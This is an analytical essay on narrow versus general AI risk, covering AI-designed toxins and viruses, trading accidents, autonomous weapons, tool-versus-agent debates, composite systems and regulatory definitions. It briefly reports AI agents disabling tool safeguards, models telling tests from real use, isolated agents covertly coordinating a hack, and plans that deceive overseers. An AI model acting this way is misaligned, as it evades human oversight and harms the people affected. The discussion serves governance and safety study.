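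## Narrow systems that can do great harm

A narrow system can stay completely under control and still do great harm. A missile that always hits its chosen target is very controllable, and it kills people. A system is harmless only if nobody gets hurt when people use it, however well they can control it. The Go program KataGo is harmless, although its developers have struggled for years to correct its blunders.

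The main argument for narrow AI is that people can control it. That control gives power to whoever operates the system, and it protects everyone else only if the operator is well-meaning and careful. Narrowness may help prevent a system from acting against its operator, but it doesn't stop an operator from using the system to hurt people, and it does little to limit the harm when an operator makes a mistake with a very fast system.

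### A drug-discovery program turned towards toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to search for new medicines. An arms-control conference in Switzerland invited it to speak about how people might misuse such software. "The thought had never previously struck us", its researchers wrote afterwards, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

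To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues set the company's software to search for toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which appeared to be even more toxic.

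Nobody made any of these molecules. The predictions of their toxicity could be wrong, and some of them might be impossible to produce. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to manufacture a substance, store it and deliver it without being caught or poisoned. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey*, a reply to Urbina's team, that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This is a good point about anyone content with a known agent, but it is less reassuring about new ones, which a chemical supplier would be less likely to recognise.

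The software was about as controllable as AI gets. It did what its operators asked, affected nothing outside the computer and stopped when it had finished. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that people can control narrow systems, but it shows that such control gives little protection against harm when the operators' aims change.

### Biological design models

Similar concerns apply to AI models trained on proteins and DNA, which Smith, Rose and colleagues describe as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. One of the most powerful is Evo 2, which learned from the DNA of organisms of every kind. Researchers trained it further on viruses that infect only bacteria, then used it to design new ones. Of 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, the laboratory that led the project. Such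 viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. They confirmed that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, and that its attempts at dangerous viral proteins were "effectively random". But other researchers later restored a modest ability of this kind with further training. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that filtering the data alone is not enough.

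Evo 2 can't write a letter or play chess, so most people would call it narrow. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts biological models like it as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology. Under a rule that exempted narrow systems, no one would know whether Evo 2 was exempt until this disagreement was settled.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London rated 57 leading biological tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning each case needs a closer look. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download and change them. Chan and colleagues note that the ratings showed no correlation between how dangerous a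 tool's abilities were and how hard it was to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

These ratings describe what the tools might contribute to an attack, not how likely an attack is. As of September 2026, no published study had reported researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. Chan and colleagues think the need for practical laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier.

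### Whether generality makes misuse worse

A general model can recognise what a user is trying to do, so developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons. These narrow tools lack that safeguard, because a model that receives one DNA sequence and returns another cannot detect what its user intends. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that protection has to come from outside the model, for example from limits on who may use it.

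But general models also help people who couldn't otherwise use the specialised tools. Many of these tools require expertise in both biology and computing, because a user has to choose the right one, prepare the input, write scripts and interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that agents could do much of this work for beginners and help experts design more dangerous things. It also cites experiments in which agents could ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards.

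So far, general models have helped novices more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a trial of 153 participants in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

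On balance, generality probably makes misuse worse, at least when people can download the model, because they can then remove its refusals and still use its abilities. The balance is less clear when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a user.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Automated trading shows how a narrow system can cause harm that nobody intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% from the previous day's close, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. In a joint report that September, US regulators traced the fall to an already nervous market and one large sale.

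An investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to offer 9% of the total volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, it would offer 900. But high-speed trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. If this raised the volume to 30,000, the selling program would offer 2,700, even though there were no new buyers.

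In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The cause of the crash is still disputed. Prosecutors later argued that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to it with fake orders.

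Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 was simpler. The American trading firm was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. On that server, a setting meant to switch on the new code switched on a disused function instead. The function sent orders over and over because it no longer detected when they had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

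Knight's staff could have switched everything off. Instead, without knowing which part was at fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

None of this required machine learning. People had written the instructions and could read every line, which no one can do with a neural network. An off switch was of limited use because the programs did so much damage before people understood what was happening.

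A more general system might have prevented both accidents. Almost anyone who understood what trading is for would question buying and selling hundreds of millions of shares to fill 212 orders. A general model could therefore be a good supervisor if it were allowed to halt trading but not to place orders. A general agent that did the trading itself could make things worse, especially if it could also move money or rewrite its own software. The programs of 2010 and 2012 could fail only by placing bad orders, so a limit on orders could contain them.

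### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Some are very simple. Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990, has to recognise only one kind of signal. It circles over an area until it detects enemy radar, then dives into the source and explodes. Such weapons are designed to do harm, so better control makes them more useful to an army but not harmless.

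Human approval may not help much when people have little time to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they relied on that classification. They shot the jet down, killing both people on board.

Greater generality could make some attacks less indiscriminate. The laws of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Harpy can't do this because it can't detect a hospital beside a radar. A general system might detect the hospital, or recognize that a soldier is trying to surrender. It might also refuse an unlawful order, as some human soldiers do.

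The same ability to refuse would be alarming in a system with the wrong goals. A general weapon could plan a campaign, adapt to new defences and resist the people trying to disarm it. Narrow weapons are much less likely to turn on their owners, but that does not protect the people they are aimed at. A ruler who orders an attack on a crowd normally needs many soldiers to cooperate, but with enough obedient machines, a few people could carry it out.

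Supporters of narrow AI don't claim that narrowness makes weapons acceptable. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, reported in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) that ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty at a New York forum it co-sponsored. Before a UN conference that November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to start treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

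### Whether societies can govern these risks

Aguirre calls the dangers of AI tools "risks we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies", though his answer to whether people can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". He observes that a rich criminal could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a willing team. AI could offer the same skill with complete loyalty. He would therefore restrict the public release of powerful systems, much as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons and explosives.

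Financial markets give this view some support. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares, and a new rule required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders. Knight broke that rule and paid a $12 million penalty. The rule did not prevent the accident, but the company responsible bore most of the loss.

Someone who designs a virus or toxin on a computer usually has to order DNA to make it, and many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Researchers found that protein-design software could produce variants that this screening missed. They warned those responsible for the screening before publishing, and a revised version did substantially better. Urbina's team recommended that developers offer models through a controlled interface instead of handing out copies. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026)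 proposes restricting the small share of biological data that would help most with misuse and leaving the rest open. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND has suggested nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, including disrupting access to materials and preparing public health services.

The comparison with markets has limits. Regulators learned from the flash crash because the economy survived it and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Nobody can reverse an epidemic, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Still, the supporters are right that narrow tools leave more opportunities to intervene. An attacker using one has to buy materials, find a laboratory and do the work, and suppliers or the police may notice at any stage. A superhuman agent that had escaped control could anticipate attempts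 to stop it and work around them.

### Sorting systems by dangerous ability

If narrow systems can be this dangerous, governments could classify AI by the harm it makes possible, regardless of its breadth. Aguirre's licensing scheme partly does this. It increases scrutiny with a system's general capability, but he says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive".

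The largest AI companies already sort their general models this way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe similar thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) extends the idea to specialised tools, with an "if-then" plan that links each hazardous ability to a response from policymakers.

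This approach would cover the toxic-molecule software, which a rule against general systems would not. A limit on training compute would also fail to cover many dangerous tools. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

But sorting systems by ability works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test, and even the right test can miss one. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. A system's breadth is useful evidence because a broader system probably has more untested abilities.

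Some systems are also dangerous without being especially capable. Knight's program could do little except send orders, and it was dangerous because it sent them quickly, with the firm's money, to a real market. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that risk assessments have concentrated on deliberate misuse, although AI may also make laboratory accidents more likely by leading more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories to work with dangerous materials. Those accidents would depend on training and equipment as much as on what the AI can do.

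Chan and colleagues partly address this problem by rating abilities together with access and possible consequences. They consider protein design a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one when the user can also order DNA or let an agent run the experiments. The rating therefore applies to the whole combination of people, software and equipment, and it can change even if the protein model stays the same. An inspector who tested each program separately could approve them all and still miss what they can do together. The inspector could also approve a narrow tool that harms nobody directly but speeds up research on more powerful AI.

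## How narrow tools combine into general systems and turn into agents

Even if developers built only safe, narrow tools, someone could later turn a tool into an agent by letting it carry out its own advice, or connect several tools into a system that does far more than any of them could alone. Neither step requires a scientific breakthrough, and both can save money.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tool AI

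Karnofsky's 2012 case for tool AI, which he modelled on Google Maps, depended on programmers being able to separate working out the best action from carrying it out. Instead of carrying out the action, a tool would explain its likely consequences and the other good options. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all existing software, and he expected it to be possible in AGI too.

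He also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data could explain what it needed and why, instead of collecting it. A tool could help improve itself, if the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. He had less of an answer to the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He thought security measures would be needed to stop them.

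Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a program fitting this simple description would need four components that nobody knew how to build. One would work out what the user wants, one would predict the consequences of actions, one would find good plans without trying every possibility, and one would explain the chosen plan. A mistake in any of them could be dangerous even if the program only displayed text.

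He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard planning is. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but finding the shortest solution is much harder. It took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To do better than people at such problems, an AI would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is far more than scoring routes on a map.

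Explaining a plan can be just as hard. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted just by reading the sequence.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for some plans than for others. Scientists can make the protein and test it without understanding how the AI found it, but nobody can try out a plan for ending a war before adopting it. Advice is therefore safest on tasks where people can easily check the results, and these tasks often suit narrow AI.

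Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally involves people in its decisions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without prompting anyone for permission. People mostly notice the programs that do prompt them. Developers keep a person involved when the person's judgement is worth the delay, and he thought it usually wasn't.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would beat tools both economically and intellectually.

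The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the slowest part of a process. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time at the start, then improving the software alone can speed up the process by at most:

1 ÷ *h*

Suppose a trading program and the person who approves its trades each take one second. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of the whole process. Removing the person removes that limit, and the faster the program gets, the greater the speedup from removing them.

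People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose it has to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it tests random temperatures, it would need on the order of a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, which takes about ten tests. Gwern applies the same reasoning to how long a network computes, which examples it trains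 on, how engineers design it and which experiments it runs. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out the damage the agent might do while learning.

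The argument about intelligence uses a very broad idea of action. Choosing which photograph to study next gives a system no power over anyone, and AlphaGo's practice games took place entirely inside a computer. AlphaGo's developers could have used the finished program as a tool that only displays good moves. So the argument gives developers a reason to let systems make choices during training, but a weaker reason to let the finished product act in the world. The argument is strongest when the necessary data can come only from acting in the world, as in a laboratory or a business.

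### What happened when language models became agents

Language models at first seemed to be evidence against Gwern's argument. Around 2023, a contributor to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, called the leading systems "extremely non-agentic" and was surprised that they had become so general without agency. These systems had learned from text that people had written, without choosing any of it. Another contributor replied that development was still heading towards agents.

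That reply has held up well. Aguirre says companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". The strongest public models now work as agents. According to *Law-Following AI*, a proposal for making agents obey the law, AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer.

Gwern's economic argument looks right for general models, because companies gave them tools and longer tasks once the models were reliable enough to handle them. The evidence for the argument about intelligence is mixed. Models gained broad ability by learning to predict text, which didn't require them to act, but some of the improvement since then has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

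Many tools have remained tools. AlphaFold still only predicts structures, and DeepMind's hurricane model still leaves the warnings to forecasters. Taking an hour for human judgement does little harm when a storm is five days away. There is much more pressure to remove people from decisions made in a fraction of a second, as in high-speed trading.

### Comprehensive AI Services

A world could contain many AI agents without any of them being general. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, an idea he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services may be agents, but only within their own tasks.

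Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text, and then it would stop. His proposal therefore limits each service's purpose, but not necessarily its knowledge.

The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new services. When someone requests a task that no existing service can do, the development service interprets the request, asks about anything unclear and suggests a design. It then builds and tests the new service, and monitors it in use. In time the collection could do any task, although no single service could do them all.

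Drexler gives several reasons this would be safer than one general agent. A finished service doesn't need the ability to redesign itself, so people can test a product that stays the same. A task with a deadline and a budget gives a service little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. Services communicate through defined channels, which people can monitor even if they can't interpret the networks at either end.

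Drexler argues that the pressure for speed may lead companies to hand quick, tactical decisions to AI, but that in strategy the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest it to a person. He expects senior people to keep their authority, partly because they will want to.

In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

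### Four tools in a laboratory

An invented example shows how limited parts can add up to something more general. A company wants an enzyme that keeps working at 70°C, and it has four tools:

- A **planner** reads a goal and the results so far, and writes a list of next steps. It can only produce text.
- A **search tool** finds published papers and protein sequences.
- A **coder** writes programs and runs them on a computer with no internet connection.
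- A **lab robot** follows written instructions to make proteins and measure how well they work.

A short, ordinary program passes the output of each tool to the next. The planner suggests looking at microbes from hot springs, and the search tool returns 20 related enzymes. The coder compares them and designs 96 variants, which the robot makes and tests. The coder then works out which changes helped, and the planner uses this to plan the next round.

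After five rounds, the system has tested 480 variants and may have found an enzyme that the search tool alone could not have found, because no publication describes it. Alone, the robot would have kept repeating its last instructions, and the planner and coder would have had no measurements to learn from.

The combined system is an agent because it pursues a goal over many steps and changes its approach when something fails. No one altered the four tools. The agency comes from the loop that connects them, which might be 50 lines of code. The AI agents that designed aptamers over three rounds of laboratory tests worked in a similar way.

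How much human approval slows the work depends on the length of each round. If the robot needs 24 hours per round and a scientist needs one hour to review the next plan, five rounds take 125 hours instead of 120, a delay the company can easily accept. But if the same tools were fixing software in one-minute rounds, an hour's review each time would make the work take 61 times as long, and the company would be tempted to drop the review.

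The planner and the coder matter most for how general the whole system is. The planner has to interpret whatever the experiments find, so in practice it would probably be a general language model. The coder determines how far the system can expand. As long as the coder only analyses measurements, the company has an automated enzyme laboratory. But if someone gives the coder internet access and lets it train new models, it can add tools to the system, much as Drexler's development service does.

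### Objections to the services model

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, presented Drexler with a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo thought many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. A network could learn its own way to divide the work, but people might not understand the parts. Ngo remarked that calling those parts services would then make as much sense as calling each lobe of the brain a service.

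Ngo also worried about the overseer that would coordinate the services. To combine them for any task, it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler might break the overseer into bounded services too, but Ngo doubted that the result would be competitive.

Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected that AI services would come before a general agent but that the agent would eventually outperform them. In vision and language, a single network trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts.

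Language models have since proved both Drexler and his critics partly right. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, pointed out that his report had neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many jobs. Training every service from scratch would be extremely wasteful. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy went further and saw a trend towards one huge, unified system. Yet companies do divide work among many copies of a model, each with its own instructions and tools. In the enzyme laboratory, a single language model could be both the planner and the coder, with only their permissions separating the two roles.

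In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked what would stop someone from assembling the services into an AGI as soon as they could. He imagined someone altering a planning service to write plans for machines to carry out instead of for people to read. If asked to cure cancer, the service might produce a plan that included deceiving anyone who would interfere, even though its own task was bounded. Shah replied that the deception would be a goal of the plan and not of the service. He thought this would make it easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. People could reject such a plan only if they still read the plans and could recognise the deception, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2012.

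### AI that is good only at AI research

A specialised service that automates AI research could undo a policy of building only narrow AI. Drexler argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. He cites programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and training rules, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. Such a program is narrow by almost any measure, since it can't write a sentence, but it can help improve a general-purpose language model.

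Tools have always helped people make better tools. In the 2008 post that opens his published debate with Yudkowsky on the subject, the economist Robin Hanson notes that this can happen in loops, with each kind of tool helping to improve the next.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each round speeds up the next. Suppose the first generation of AI research tools takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes 80% as long as the one before. The total time for any number of generations would stay below:

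12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

In theory, this allows unlimited generations within five years. But if discoveries get harder and each generation takes 10% longer than the last, progress slows instead. By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research can be at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Experiments that take months to run impose a similar limit.

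Aguirre regards AI that matches human AI researchers as a critical threshold that would probably lead to a runaway increase in ability. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a similar forecast from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman agents to develop "even more powerful successors". Both are predictions, but AI agents can already do some AI research, as in the automated alignment research described earlier.

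An AI system that could do all of AI research probably could not be narrow. It would have to read papers, write code, design experiments and judge which results matter, and a system that can do all this probably has much of what it needs for other sciences. It would then be limited to AI research by the job people gave it rather than by its abilities. Narrow tools can still do parts of the job, such as tuning the settings for a training run, and this makes general models cheaper or better.

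Drexler wants to separate rapid research from dangerous self-improvement. Fixed tools would develop other fixed tools, while people guided and monitored the process from outside. But he accepts that these services would also make it easier to build dangerous general agents, and he hopes that by then people will have used superhuman services to build strong defences. Wei Dai saw no reason to expect dangerous agents to arrive late enough for that. As far as he could tell, Drexler was assuming that AGI needed conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. General models that act as agents have since arrived sooner than the services model suggested, which makes a long period of preparation look less likely.

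### Why raising one property tends to raise the others

Aguirre admits that pushing one of his three properties hard tends to raise the others, and the enzyme laboratory shows why. If the planner becomes more capable and makes fewer mistakes, the scientist has less reason to review its plans, so the system becomes more autonomous. It can then choose more of its own experiments, which makes it more capable, as Gwern argued. A system that works alone for weeks will also meet problems outside its speciality, such as a broken pump or a late delivery, and the company will want it to handle those too, which makes it more general. Generality also increases autonomy, because a model that can write code can operate almost any equipment with a software connection.

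The links are much weaker for self-contained tasks. Years of training made KataGo far better at Go without giving it any ability outside the game, because nothing outside the game would have helped it win.

### Keeping people in charge of the whole

Aguirre recommends composite systems, in which several AI models and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some parts might be impossible to interpret, but none of them would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. The parts might work faster if they communicated in a form that people couldn't read, but he thinks human understanding should take priority.

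By Aguirre's own account, a composite system has two of the three dangerous properties, and its safety depends on keeping the third, autonomy, low. The design makes this easier by creating places where people can read a message, block it or require approval, but it doesn't make anyone use them. Ngo expected companies to remove people for efficiency. He argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, there is no reason to keep the chief executive. Aguirre relies on limits on computing power to counter this pressure. If nobody may train one enormous model, building a transparent system from smaller parts becomes the practical choice. His composite systems therefore need a legal limit as well as good engineering.

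In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to how institutions carry out large projects. Competing AI models would propose plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems would carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan, while monitors looked for problems. He thinks collusion among the models would be difficult because some would be assigned to criticise or check the others. People could then trust the organisation without trusting every part of it.

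This depends on the parts differing enough to catch one another's mistakes. If the planner, critic and monitor are all versions of one foundation model, they may share a flaw, just as several Go programs lost to the same trick. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* raises this concern, but adds that having only a few base models would also make them easier to control. Separate agents can also cooperate without permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident doesn't test Drexler's full design, which includes critics and monitors, but it shows that starting agents separately isn't enough to keep them apart.

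Testing therefore has to cover the whole system as well as its parts. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, a report from a policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that governments may need to subsidise such tests for smaller companies. In the enzyme laboratory, the testers would run all four tools together, with the permissions the tools would have in real use, and repeat the tests whenever someone adds another tool or stops reviewing the plans.

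## How laws and draft treaties draw the line

A law that treats narrow and general AI differently must define each in terms an official can apply to a particular model. The European Union has such a law in force. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the plan in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would go much further and forbid some models altogether. All three rely heavily on training compute, although it does not measure generality.

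### The European Union's definition

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendments to the Act, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change this definition.

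The definition doesn't say how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. The EU's executive offered an interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Training it took more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

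The presumption can be wrong in either direction. Models that can only transcribe speech, enlarge images, forecast the weather or play games don't count as general-purpose, however much computation went into them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A transcription model may therefore meet both conditions, since it produces text, without fitting the definition. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP may still qualify if it can do enough different things. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

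The output condition identifies generality better than the compute condition does. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission treats language as a strong sign of generality because language is central to reasoning, storing knowledge and communicating. DeepMind's hurricane model would fail the output condition no matter how long it trained. The compute condition mainly excludes small language models. The Commission raised its threshold tenfold from the 10²² FLOP in an April 2025 draft.

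When the Commission's AI Office wrote the draft, it considered the available tests of models "too immature" to give reliable criteria for classifying them, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*.

A company whose model counts as general-purpose has fairly light duties. It must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must then also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, unless the Commission accepts evidence that the presumption is wrong.

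None of this prevents a company from building AGI. Aguirre considers that one of the Act's two main flaws. The other is its limited reach, since enforcement against American companies is weak and military AI is exempt.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 when it was called the Singularity Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its researchers present the plan in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

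The treaty text defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to. It assumes instead that anyone who breaks its limits on training without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits are:

- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers can train freely.
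- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, governments must report each training run in advance to a new international agency, hand over the code and let inspectors see the data. The agency can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training is banned.

Scher and colleagues say that runs in the middle band need approval, but according to the notes on the website, they only need to be reported. The difference is small in practice because, under the treaty text, 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval. However, the agency can extend that period or refuse a run if it doesn't get enough access to the data.

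The ban starts below the level that leading models had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would therefore hold general-purpose AI roughly where it stood rather than replace it with narrow AI.

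To enforce the ban, governments would have to inspect every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban.

The treaty makes an exception for narrow AI. The agency's council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The treaty does not define "narrow", and the council would decide case by case. This avoids having to measure generality, but a system used in a single field is not necessarily narrow. Microsoft's medical diagnosis program, for example, got most of its ability from OpenAI's general model o3. A council that looked only at the purpose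 might approve a general model because doctors would use it.

The plan also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues want to stop work that would make general models more capable, but they want people to be able to build useful narrow ones. Inspectors would check that training runs in the middle band used only approved methods. This would partly cover general training methods such as MuZero's, which a rule about finished networks would miss.

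But researchers often can't tell in advance whether a method will be general. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were working mainly on translation. An official who approved research with narrow aims would probably have approved theirs.

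### Aguirre's tiers, liability and caps

Aguirre separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. He thinks a prohibition needs the most precise definition possible, but he accepts "many gray areas" in rules for managing the rest.

His prohibition has two caps. No AI model could be produced using more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when he proposed the figure in March 2025. No system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The second cap is meant to address the problem of the slow chief executive by preventing AI from running too fast for people to supervise.

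Below the caps, the rules depend on how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) are strong:

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One strong property | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two strong properties | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
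| RT-3 | All three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Anything above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

In this table, narrowness lowers a system's tier by one step, just as weakness or passivity does. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert and a brilliant chatbot that never acts on its own would both be in RT-2, the car because it is narrow and the chatbot because it is passive.

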